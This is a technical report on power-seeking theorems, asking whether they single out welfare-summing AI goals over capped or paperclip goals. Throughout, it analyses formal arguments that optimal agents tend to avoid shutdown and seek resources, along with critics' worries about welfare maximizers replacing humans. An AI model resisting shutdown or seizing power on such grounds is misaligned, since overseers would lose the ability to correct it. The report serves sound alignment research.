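# Whether power-seeking theorems single out goals that sum welfare

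## The question, the goals compared and the decision model

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose well by the standard of their own goals. Each theorem covers a class of environments and a class of goals, and shows that in those environments, agents with most of those goals (in some results, all) favour options that leave them more power. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Researchers cite the theorems in debates over whether advanced AI systems would resist shutdown or take resources that humans need. The theorems also bear on a narrower dispute about an AI that aims to maximise total welfare in the world.

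Critics hold that an AI designed to maximize total welfare would be especially dangerous. Its goal comes from total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that if AI systems turn out to be sentient and can get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of power, the total would be highest with every resource going to machines, even if people got nothing. The commentary mainly criticizes people at AI companies who hold the theory, but its reasoning also applies to a machine that has the theory as a goal. Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) directly argues that systems that optimize wellbeing might rate it a substantial improvement to replace humans with "super-beneficiaries", beings that convert resources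 into wellbeing much more efficiently than humans do.

D'Alessandro makes the more general point, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, that standard consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, recommends unsafe acts whenever those acts maximize expected utility. But his main thesis is that AI systems that follow an ethics of duties need not be especially safe either, so his paper gives weak support to the claim that welfare is the problem.

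The common reply to the critics is that nearly every final goal (something an agent values for its own sake) gives reason to seek power. An AI that wants to make paperclips also does better if it stays on and controls more material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, states in *The Problem* that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays operational, and that power and resources further most goals. The formal support for the reply is a proof by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, that in certain environments most reward functions make power-seeking optimal. If the reply is right, the welfare maximizer is dangerous for the same reason as almost any capable agent pursuing a goal, and replacing welfare with another goal would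 add little safety.

The reply addresses only part of the charge, however. The critics object both to what a welfare maximizer might do to gain control and to the world it would then make, which might have no humans in it. A result about keeping options open bears on the first objection but doesn't settle the second. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking tends to disempower others.

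A position between the two camps locates the danger in goals that are never finished. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents will, in almost all cases, adopt the sub-goal of disempowering others if their objectives are open-ended, always increasing and held with mathematical certainty. The paper offers no proof, and it puts as much weight on the certainty as on the open-endedness. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, reaches a similar view by considering exceptions. It says that maximizing utility seems to create an interest in controlling everything for many utility functions, but perhaps not for one that is easily satiable or concerns only the near future.

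### The informal thesis

The reply rests on an older idea, instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He later gave a short argument for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that is turned off plays no chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. The usual formulation of instrumental convergence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called some instrumental values convergent because attaining them improves an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore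 likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

The phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify a number or a strength. Bostrom also allows that an agent without cheap technology, or one that faces rivals of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources. The thesis remains in dispute. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reports that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad find the support for convergent power-seeking lacking. He concludes that the claim contains some truth but may predict little about agents whose goals are unknown.

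### Four goals

A welfare sum differs from a capped paperclip goal both in what the goal is about and in whether more eventually stops being better. This report compares four goals to separate these two differences.

| | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | total welfare, $W$ | the smaller of $W$ and 100 |
| Paperclips | number of paperclips, $n$ | the smaller of $n$ and 32 |

A welfare sum ranks outcomes by the total welfare of all individuals, at all places and times. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes a related concept from economics, the utilitarian welfare function, which adds up the utilities of all members of society with equal weight. In Barrington's example, the resources that would make one hundred humans happy could instead make one million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. If a happy human counts as 1, the humans total 100 and the super-beneficiaries total 10 million,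 so the second outcome ranks higher, with 100,000 times as much welfare.

The individuals need not be very happy for this to happen. In a case that *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, one population has 10 billion people with excellent lives and another has 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. If each person has 100 units of welfare in the smaller population and 0.2 in the larger, the totals are 1,000 billion and 2,000 billion, so the larger population ranks higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Some proposals soften the goal. In a compromise that AI Frontiers attributes to Carl Shulman and Bostrom, for example, humans keep 0.01% of resources. An AI with that rule in its goal would no longer have a pure welfare sum as its goal, because it would accept a smaller total for the sake of the humans.

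A capped welfare goal matches the uncapped goal up to a stated level and then stops rising. With the cap at 100, fifty happy humans score 50, sixty score 60, and both of Barrington's outcomes score 100. The capped goal ranks those two outcomes as equal, so it gives no reason either to replace the hundred humans or to keep them. A cap limits how much there is to gain, but anyone who wants the goal to protect particular people has to add that separately.

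The uncapped paperclip goal always ranks a world with more paperclips above one with fewer. The capped goal is adapted from Bostrom's example of an agent that aims "to make 32 paperclips", which he used to argue that a limited goal need not limit behaviour. The agent maximizes expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. After making 32 paperclips, it may be only 99% sure that it counted them correctly and that all of them meet the specification. A further check that raises this to 99.9% has some expected value, and so does the check after that. The gains shrink steeply, but the agent keeps acquiring resources and testing as long as using resources has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility.

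The example also shows that capping a goal differs from satisficing, which means accepting any outcome above a threshold. A satisficer might stop at 99%, but an agent with a capped goal may still be a maximizer, as Bostrom's is. The difference matters outside philosophy because some safety researchers hope to use AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Even *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which supports the idea, warns that AIs with unintended motivations of this kind would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

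### States, actions and rewards

Proving anything about goals in general requires a model in which a goal is a mathematical object. Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has finite sets of states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, possibly with some element of chance.

A small example has five states. A machine in a paperclip factory begins in START, where its operators have asked it to shut down. If it complies, it moves to OFF. Every action in OFF leads back to OFF, which makes it a terminal state, the usual way to represent shutdown in these models. If the machine keeps running instead, it moves to DEPOT, and from there it can go to one of two workshops, NORTH or SOUTH, and stay there permanently.

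A policy assigns an action to each state. From START, the machine has three options: comply, carry on to NORTH, or carry on to SOUTH. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. In this example, the reward is the number of paperclips the works produces per step: none in START or DEPOT, 3 in NORTH and 1 in SOUTH. In OFF it is 2, because the staff go on making paperclips by hand after the machine has stopped. The reward in a shutdown state needn't be zero, because it measures how well the world meets the goal, and the world continues without the agent.

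The discount rate $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, so the value of a course of action is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $s_0$, $s_1$ and so on are the states that the agent passes through. An optimal policy is one that makes this value as large as possible from every state. For the machine in START, complying brings 2 at every step from the first onwards, and going to NORTH brings nothing at the first step and 3 at every step afterwards:

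$$\text{comply: } \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{NORTH: } \frac{3\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

NORTH is better than complying when $3\gamma > 2$, or $\gamma > 2/3$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, complying has a value of 2 and NORTH has a value of 1.5, so the optimal policy complies. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 18 and 24.3, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown. SOUTH is never optimal.

The machine avoids OFF only when another outcome has a higher number that is still worth more after one step of discounting. The calculation does not include a wish to survive. Swapping the numbers for OFF and NORTH, so that OFF brings 3 and NORTH brings 2, makes complying optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems count such reassignments.

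The other goals can also be written as rewards on states, with some care. For a welfare sum, each state's reward is the total welfare of everyone alive while the world is in that state. A welfare sum counts all times equally, but a discount rate below 1 gives later welfare less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, welfare a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as welfare now. At $\gamma = 1$, the running total can grow without limit, and Turner and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step.

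A cap can limit either the reward at each step or the total over the whole history. A cap on the reward at each step, such as "no more than 100 units of welfare count at any one time", requires no change to the model. With a cap on the total, such as a goal of 32 paperclips in all, the states must record how many paperclips the factory has already made, because reward depends only on the present state.

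The model also idealizes the agent. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent behaviour, but they acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

### What "single out" could mean

The claim that a power-seeking theorem singles out welfare sums could mean that the theorem assumes one, which can be checked by reading its premises. As Tarsney points out, the theorems in the reinforcement-learning literature assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. That sum is over moments of time, and in the example above it added up paperclips, so assuming it is not the same as assuming a sum of welfare.

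The claim could also mean that a theorem covers many kinds of goals but reaches a stronger conclusion for welfare sums. For instance, it might conclude that welfare sums favour avoiding shutdown in more environments than other goals do, or that they justify giving up more to avoid it. Establishing this would require a comparison, because a proof that the welfare sum and the paperclip count both favour staying on would not show which of them, if either, justifies taking the larger risk or doing the greater harm to stay on.

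The claim could instead be about coverage, meaning that the theorem applies to welfare sums but not to capped goals. This version matters most to anyone who hopes to make an AI safer by giving it a goal it can fully meet. It would still fall short of what the critics say if the theorem also applied to the uncapped paperclip goal, because the missing cap, rather than welfare, would then explain the difference. The word "applies" also needs care when a theorem concerns most goals in a class, because goals in the same class can recommend different actions. The machine's original reward function and the version with OFF and NORTH exchanged belong to the same class, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ one recommends carrying on and the other recommends shutting down.

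## What the theorems prove when they say "most reward functions"

In the factory example, swapping the rewards for OFF and NORTH turned a goal that favours carrying on into one that favours shutdown. Turner and colleagues rely on such swaps in their proofs. They describe an agent's options without mentioning any goal, then count how many ways of distributing the rewards make each option best.

### Options and POWER

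The goal-free description of a course of action is its visit distribution, which lists the discounted time that the agent spends in each state. The machine in START has three of these. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are:

| Course of action | START | DEPOT | NORTH | SOUTH | OFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Go to NORTH | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to SOUTH | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

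Every row adds up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying each entry by the reward for its state and adding the results gives the value of the course of action. With the original rewards, complying comes to 9 × 2 = 18 and NORTH to 8.1 × 3 = 24.3, as before. In general, a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ has the visit distribution

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

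where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with 1 for the state at time $t$ and 0 for every other state. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance events, if the environment has any. The goal enters only when someone multiplies this list by a list of rewards.

Some visit distributions are not uniquely best under any reward function. If the machine could walk back and forth between the two workshops, for example, staying in the better workshop would always do at least as well. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and leave them out of several of their conditions.

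To turn power into a number, they start with a single reward function $R$. The best value that the agent can get from state $s$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, measures how well it can achieve that goal. Averaging over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments, gives the quantity they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

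The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The result is roughly the reward per step that the agent could get from the next step onwards, averaged over goals.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in OFF receives OFF's reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. An agent in DEPOT can pick the better of two workshops, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. DEPOT therefore has more POWER than OFF. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Carrying on therefore seeks more POWER than complying.

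This ranking depends on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on a goal that gives 1 for OFF and 0 for everything else, the POWER of OFF is 1 and that of DEPOT is 0. Turner and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their shutdown state. They use permutations to say that one state usually has more POWER than another without first choosing a distribution of goals.

### Permutations, orbits and the "most" inequality

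A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but reassigns them among the states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. The rewards for the factory's five states are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the orbit has 60 members (it would have 120 if all five numbers were different). A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit. A goal that is known exactly counts as a distribution with all its weight on one reward function, so the theorems don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

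Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the goal. They might be the POWER of two states, or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues write $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ when the following holds for every $\mathcal{D}$ in the class they are considering:

$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|$$

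The vertical bars mean "the number of". The inequality must hold in each orbit separately, which is demanding because no orbit can have a majority that goes the other way. In other respects it is weaker than the usual meaning of "most". It counts only strict preferences, so members that rate the two options equally are left out of both sides. A reward function that gives every state the same number is the only member of its orbit, and it satisfies the inequality with zero on each side. An even split also satisfies it. Several of the results therefore add a condition under which the reverse inequality fails, which guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit.

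Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among the members of an orbit. They note that giving each member one vote is a choice, and that in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Critics, notably Thorstad in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), dispute the step from such a count to a forecast about real systems.

The smallest interesting case comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce it to three final outcomes. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that death has a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. The orbit has six members:

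| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival is best in four cases and death in two. The original goal is one of those two, so an agent with that goal would choose to die.

The ratio comes from swapping the value of death with the value of a fruit. In the first row, swapping death with the cherry gives the third row, and swapping death with the apple gives the last row. The same swaps turn the second row into the fifth and fourth rows, respectively. Each goal that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival, and no two of these goals share a partner.

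The general proof uses the same idea. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of visit distributions available after two different actions. Suppose that some exchange of states in pairs, called $\phi$, turns every member of $A$ into a member of $B$. Turner and colleagues then say that $B$ contains a copy of $A$. Write $V_A(r)$ for the value of the best option in $A$ under rewards $r$, and take any $r$ for which $A$ is strictly better. Then

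$$V_B(\phi \cdot r) \;\geq\; V_A(r) \;>\; V_B(r) \;\geq\; V_A(\phi \cdot r)$$

The first step holds because $B$ contains a copy of the best option in $A$, and this copy earns under the exchanged rewards what the original earned under the old ones. The middle step is the assumption that $A$ is better under $r$. The last step holds because every option in $A$ earns under the exchanged rewards what its copy in $B$ earned under the old ones. So $B$ is strictly better under $\phi \cdot r$.

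Making the exchange twice restores the original rewards, so two different goals can't have the same partner. Every member of the orbit that favours $A$ has its own partner that favours $B$, so at least as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The argument does not work in reverse if $B$ also contains options that are not copies of anything in $A$. Swapping death and the cherry in the last row of the table gives the fourth row, where survival is still best because of the apple. Because of such extra options, more goals favor $B$ than $A$.

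### The results for optimal agents

Turner and colleagues apply this argument to POWER first. Their Proposition 6.6 compares two states, $s$ and $s'$. If the options from $s$ contain a copy of the undominated options from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions of goals, at every discount rate. If $s$ also has an undominated option outside that copy, then for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that $s'$ has at least as much POWER as $s$ for most distributions.

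Proposition 6.9 compares actions rather than states. If the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions, provided $a'$ cannot lead back to the starting state. By the orbit count, $a$ is also optimal at least as often as $a'$, provided the agent has no third way from the starting state to the states that $a$ and $a'$ lead to. A third route could interfere with the proof, because exchanging the states might change the value of an option that belongs to neither action. This result also holds at every discount rate.

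A copy has to match exactly, including its timing. In the factory, complying puts the machine in OFF from the first step, while carrying on puts it in DEPOT for one step and then in a workshop. Relabelling the states cannot turn a row with entries 1 and 9 into a row with entries 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply. If the machine could also stay idle in DEPOT forever, carrying on would include an option with 1 in START and 9 in DEPOT. Swapping OFF and DEPOT would then make the two rows match, so the proposition would apply at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues concede that both propositions need "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

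Their main result, Theorem 6.13, has weaker conditions on the environment but requires the agent to have a discount rate of 1, which means it maximizes its average reward per step. Only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run then matters, so a single step in DEPOT has no effect. The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its present state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and every other undominated pattern uses entirely different states, then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. The reverse fails if the larger set has an undominated pattern outside that copy.

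In the factory, the larger set consists of staying in NORTH and staying in SOUTH, and the smaller set consists of staying in OFF. Swapping OFF and NORTH gives a copy of the smaller set inside the larger one, with SOUTH left over, and no other patterns remain. An agent that maximizes average reward should comply only when OFF has a higher reward than both workshops. Of the 60 ways to distribute the original rewards, 40 make carrying on the better choice and 20 make complying better.

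Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states in which the agent can remain indefinitely. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. If it can reach at least three, it is false that most reward functions make it optimal to end up in that one state.

The corollary treats shutdown like any other permanent state. In the factory, it holds for NORTH as much as for OFF, since each of the three permanent states has two alternatives. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Most goals give it no reason to stay there forever, but it may pass through on its way somewhere else. An agent that enters a terminal state can never leave. Since most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, the agent has to avoid the terminal state altogether. This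 is the formal argument that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and it requires a model in which shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can reach other permanent states.

The result also depends on how many shutdown outcomes the model distinguishes. If the machine could choose among three handover procedures, each leaving the factory in a different permanent condition, shutdown would offer three outcomes and the workshops two. The same theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour complying. In the full game of Pac-Man, the imbalance is large and favours survival, because immediate death leads to a single "game over" screen while survival leads to thousands of possible endings.

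An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post that corrects an earlier reading of the theory, gives the example of a student who can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. The student could still go to college after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers open and gives more power than college does. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three, when trade school would be a detour. Turner and colleagues include an environment with the same pattern in their paper. The higher-POWER state has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, but the action that leads to it has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal.

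They recommend applying the theorem at a fork, where two actions lead to long-run outcomes that do not overlap. If one side of the fork contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to that side tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. Shutdown creates such a fork because the outcomes possible after shutdown do not overlap with those possible otherwise.

### Environments that do not qualify

Critics of the paper objected online that its conditions fail in many realistic environments and that readers could easily miss this. They pointed to chance, loops and reversible actions.

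Chance is the most serious of these. Imagine a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. A full description of the state includes the ghost's position, so no policy that keeps the player alive can guarantee one particular ending, though immediate death can. The long-run pattern for immediate death puts a probability of 1 on a single state, while the patterns available to a survivor spread fractions over many states. Moving probabilities from one state to another cannot split a 1 into fractions, so the set of survival outcomes contains no copy of death.

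When a theorem's conditions aren't met, its conclusion may still be true, but in some cases it is false. Suppose that choosing a workshop in the factory sends the machine to one of two permanent states with equal odds. There are now seven states: START, DEPOT, OFF and two for each workshop. Let the rewards be penalties of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000. An agent that maximizes its average reward should comply in about 53% of the arrangements, because each workshop exposes the machine to two penalties and the larger one dominates the average. If the same seven numbers are prizes, the agent should carry on in 80% of the arrangements, because each workshop offers two chances at a large prize. Carrying on keeps more options open in both cases, but whether it is the better choice in most arrangements depends on the numbers.

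Turner and colleagues' theorems also apply to environments with randomness, provided the random events on one side have exact counterparts on the other. They acknowledge that irregular randomness can make it hard to satisfy the similarity requirement in Theorem 6.13, and they leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work. Another gap they name is partially observable environments, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. They argue that the theorem applies widely because the environments common in reinforcement learning are regular. For example, a robot that can enter any of three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run outcomes, one for each room.

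Loops can prevent the match in the same way that chance can. An agent that alternates forever between two states spends half its time in each, and no permutation turns that pattern into staying in one state. If avoiding shutdown led only to such loops, shutdown would have no copy among the alternatives.

Loops and reversible actions also make it harder to infer what an agent does next from where it ends up. Take a row of four rooms connected by one-way doors, where an agent may stay in any room indefinitely. Staying in the first room keeps all four rooms available, so it leaves the agent with more POWER than moving on. With independent random rewards and no discounting, the POWER of the first room is 4/5 and that of the second is 3/4. Yet staying in the first room for good is optimal only if that room has the highest reward, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, moving on is optimal.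 If the fourth room represents shutdown, Corollary 6.14 is still correct that ending up elsewhere is optimal for most goals, but leaving the first room and moving closer to shutdown is also optimal for most goals.

An action that the agent can undo raises the same problem. A reversible step to one side ranks high for POWER because it keeps every other outcome available, but few goals give the agent any reason to take it. The step and its alternative do not form a fork, because the outcomes that follow them overlap.

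The result also depends on what the modeller includes in a state. Suppose the state contained a complete log of the agent's commands, and the log kept growing even after shutdown, when the commands had no other effect. Every sequence of commands would then lead to a different state. Complying and refusing would each be followed by equally many distinct histories, arranged in the same way. Each side would therefore contain a copy of the other, and as many goals would favour complying as refusing. Most goals over such histories concern the log, and a shut-down agent could satisfy them as well as a running one. Shutdown avoidance reappears for goals that depend only on the rest of the world.

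This dependence on detail limits what one can conclude about an unfamiliar environment from its number of options alone. Turner and colleagues claim only sufficient conditions, and they say that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Decision rules that are not optimal

The theorems described so far assume that agents choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli replace that assumption with retargetability. A decision procedure takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training, and selects an outcome from $A$ or from $B$ with probabilities that depend on $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely into one that makes $B$ more likely. The swapping argument still works, because it does not depend on the decision being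 a good one. For most parameters, in the orbit sense, the procedure selects $B$ at least as often as $A$.

They also settle whether a larger surplus of options guarantees a larger majority of goals, a question the earlier paper left open. Suppose $n$ permutations each redirect the procedure from $A$ to $B$, and no two of them produce the same parameter. Every parameter that favours $A$ then has $n$ partners of its own that favour $B$, so in each orbit the parameters that favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to 1. The permuted parameters must also belong to the class under consideration, so if designers would only choose from a narrow class, a permutation that leads outside it does not count.

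In the Pac-Man case $n$ is 2, which matches the four-to-two split. If survival led to 500 times as many outcomes as death, and these formed 500 separate copies, at least 99.8% of the goals that were not indifferent would favour survival. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarizes the result by saying that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. The factor $n$ is a ratio between numbers of goals. It does not measure how much any one goal gains from power, since an agent might prefer the cherry to death by a wide margin or a narrow one.

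Many decision procedures qualify. An agent that picks the worst outcome according to its utility function survives in four of the six Pac-Man cases, as does one that picks the best. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which chooses better outcomes with higher probability but sometimes makes mistakes, also survives in a majority of cases. At one setting of its randomness, it chooses an outcome worth 10 over outcomes worth 5 and 0 about 99.3% of the time. The result also covers agents that satisfice and agents that draw several options at random and take the best.

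Even a rule that ignores its input and picks one of the three outcomes at random fits the definition. It picks survival two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. "Power-seeking" in this theorem therefore means ending up in the larger set of outcomes, and doesn't imply planning or any use of power to achieve a goal.

The rule that escapes, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", chooses death whatever its parameter is. Permuting the parameter never changes that choice, so most parameters in every orbit lead to death. The random rule also ignores its parameter but doesn't escape. To escape, a rule has to favour the smaller set regardless of its goal. A machine that shut down on request under every possible reward function would escape for the same reason, even if it pursued its goal competently at all other times.

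A system can also be hard to redirect because it lacks ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player rarely finds treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward for items found elsewhere can redirect it there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores well enough to be redirected. They infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They call part of this reasoning speculation, including the idea that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals.

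The same game shows that the result depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Suppose that four of the player's five starting actions are fatal and that only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the permutations exchange rewards among the five actions, at least four times as many goals favour a fatal action as favour the ladder. If the permutations exchange rewards among later outcomes, most goals favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore regard retargetability over actions alone as less worrying, though also less useful. They add that their results raise no concern about an AI whose interests align with humans', and that they don't see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

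### What the hypotheses leave out

The premises of all these theorems describe the environment and how the agent chooses. In the results on optimal action, goals include every assignment of real numbers to states, and the results on POWER require only that rewards be bounded. No premise concerns what the numbers measure or whether reward stops rising at some level, so the theorems do not assume a welfare sum or exclude a capped goal. Total welfare, a paperclip count and a paperclip count capped at 32 all enter the proofs as lists of numbers. A cap makes some entries in the list equal, and the "most" inequality does not count ties.

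## What a count of goals says about one known goal

The theorems show that most goals favour staying on, but they don't establish that a welfare maximizer probably would too. The proofs treat a welfare sum as a list of numbers. For an individual reward function, the theorems give only a count over its orbit, meaning all the ways of reassigning its numbers among the states, and this count leaves open which choice the function itself recommends. Turner and colleagues are correct that their results apply to "individual reward functions" as well as to distributions over them, but their remark seems to encourage reading the theorems as a prediction about a particular function.

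### From an orbit to one of its members

For an agent that maximizes average reward, the factory's original numbers favour carrying on, and the version with OFF and NORTH exchanged favours complying. Both reward functions belong to the same orbit, so for either one the theorem implies that at least as many members of that orbit favour carrying on as favour complying. Because this is true in both cases, it can't show which kind of goal an agent has. Comparing the rewards for OFF, NORTH and SOUTH does show this, and the count then adds no further information about that goal.

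Turner and colleagues prove one exception in an appendix. If an orbit has only one member, the "most" inequality has to hold for that member. A fully known reward function qualifies only if it rates all states equally, but a nontrivial distribution over reward functions can also qualify. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the machine's goal and treats each state's reward as an independent draw from the same range. Exchanging two states leaves these beliefs unchanged, so the theorem implies that, under these beliefs, carrying on is at least as likely to be optimal as complying. With three permanent states, the probabilities are 2/3 for carrying on and 1/3 for complying.

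So the theorems can support a prediction about a single machine if the forecaster's beliefs about its goal treat all the states alike, which they no longer do once the forecaster learns the goal.

### Welfare sums are not closed under permutation

Suppose that an AI can shut down, which leads to a world with a total welfare of 30, or stay on and bring about one of two other worlds, with totals of 20 and 0. All three outcomes are permanent, and the AI cares only about which one it ends up in. The welfare sum favours shutdown. Its orbit has six members:

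| Shutdown | First alternative | Second alternative | Best choice | Ranks these worlds by total welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | shut down | yes |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | shut down | no |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | stay on | no |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | stay on | no |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | stay on | no |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | stay on | no |

Four members favour staying on and two favour shutdown, as we would expect from the theorem. But only the first row is a welfare sum. The third row assigns a value of 30 to the world with 20 units of total welfare, and a value of 20 to the world with 30 units. An agent with that goal would choose the world with less total welfare over the one with more.

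Let $W(s)$ be the total welfare in world $s$. Measuring welfare in different units or from a different zero point replaces $W$ with $aW + b$ for some positive $a$, which ranks the worlds in the same order. The only permutation of 30, 20 and 0 that preserves this order leaves every number in place. Any other permutation produces a goal outside the set of welfare sums, so the set is not closed under permutation.

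Turner and Tadepalli's Definition 3.5 counts only the part of a parameter's orbit under permutation that lies inside the class under consideration, $\Theta$. If $\Theta$ contains every possible assignment of numbers to the three worlds, the count is four to two for staying on. If $\Theta$ contains only welfare sums, the part of the orbit inside it has a single member, and the count is one to zero for shutdown. The theorem is still true in the second case, but its hypothesis fails, so it implies nothing about that class.

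Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish the training process, which can be retargetable, from the trained policy, which can seek power. A general-purpose maximizer that accepts any goal is retargetable. Once someone installs $W$ and locks it in, later inputs make no difference. In this example the locked machine would always choose shutdown, as the "stubborn" rule always chose death in Pac-Man. If the totals were 20 for shutdown and 30 for one of the alternatives, the same machine would always stay on.

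The six rows can still be relevant if the forecaster knows that the AI's goal is $W$ but has no idea how much total welfare each outcome has. The rows then describe six ways the world might be, and the AI ranks outcomes by total welfare in all of them. If the forecaster considers the six equally likely, the probability that the AI stays on is 2/3. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on ignorance about the outcomes, which evidence can reduce. It works equally well for a paperclip maximizer if the forecaster doesn't know which outcome has the most paperclips.

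### Exchanging people and exchanging outcomes

Utilitarianism has a permutation principle, often called anonymity, which holds that it does not matter which person has which level of welfare. This principle does not imply that a permuted welfare sum is still a welfare sum, because it concerns exchanges of people, while an orbit consists of exchanges of outcomes.

Suppose that two people, Ann and Bob, live in the shutdown world, and that Ann has 20 units of welfare and Bob has 10. If they traded places, Ann would have 10 and Bob 20, and the total would still be 30. In symbols,

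$$W(s) = w_{\text{Ann}}(s) + w_{\text{Bob}}(s)$$

and exchanging the people only changes the order of the terms on the right. It gives back the same goal. Exchanging outcomes moves a total from one world $s$ to another, which gives a different goal unless the two totals were equal.

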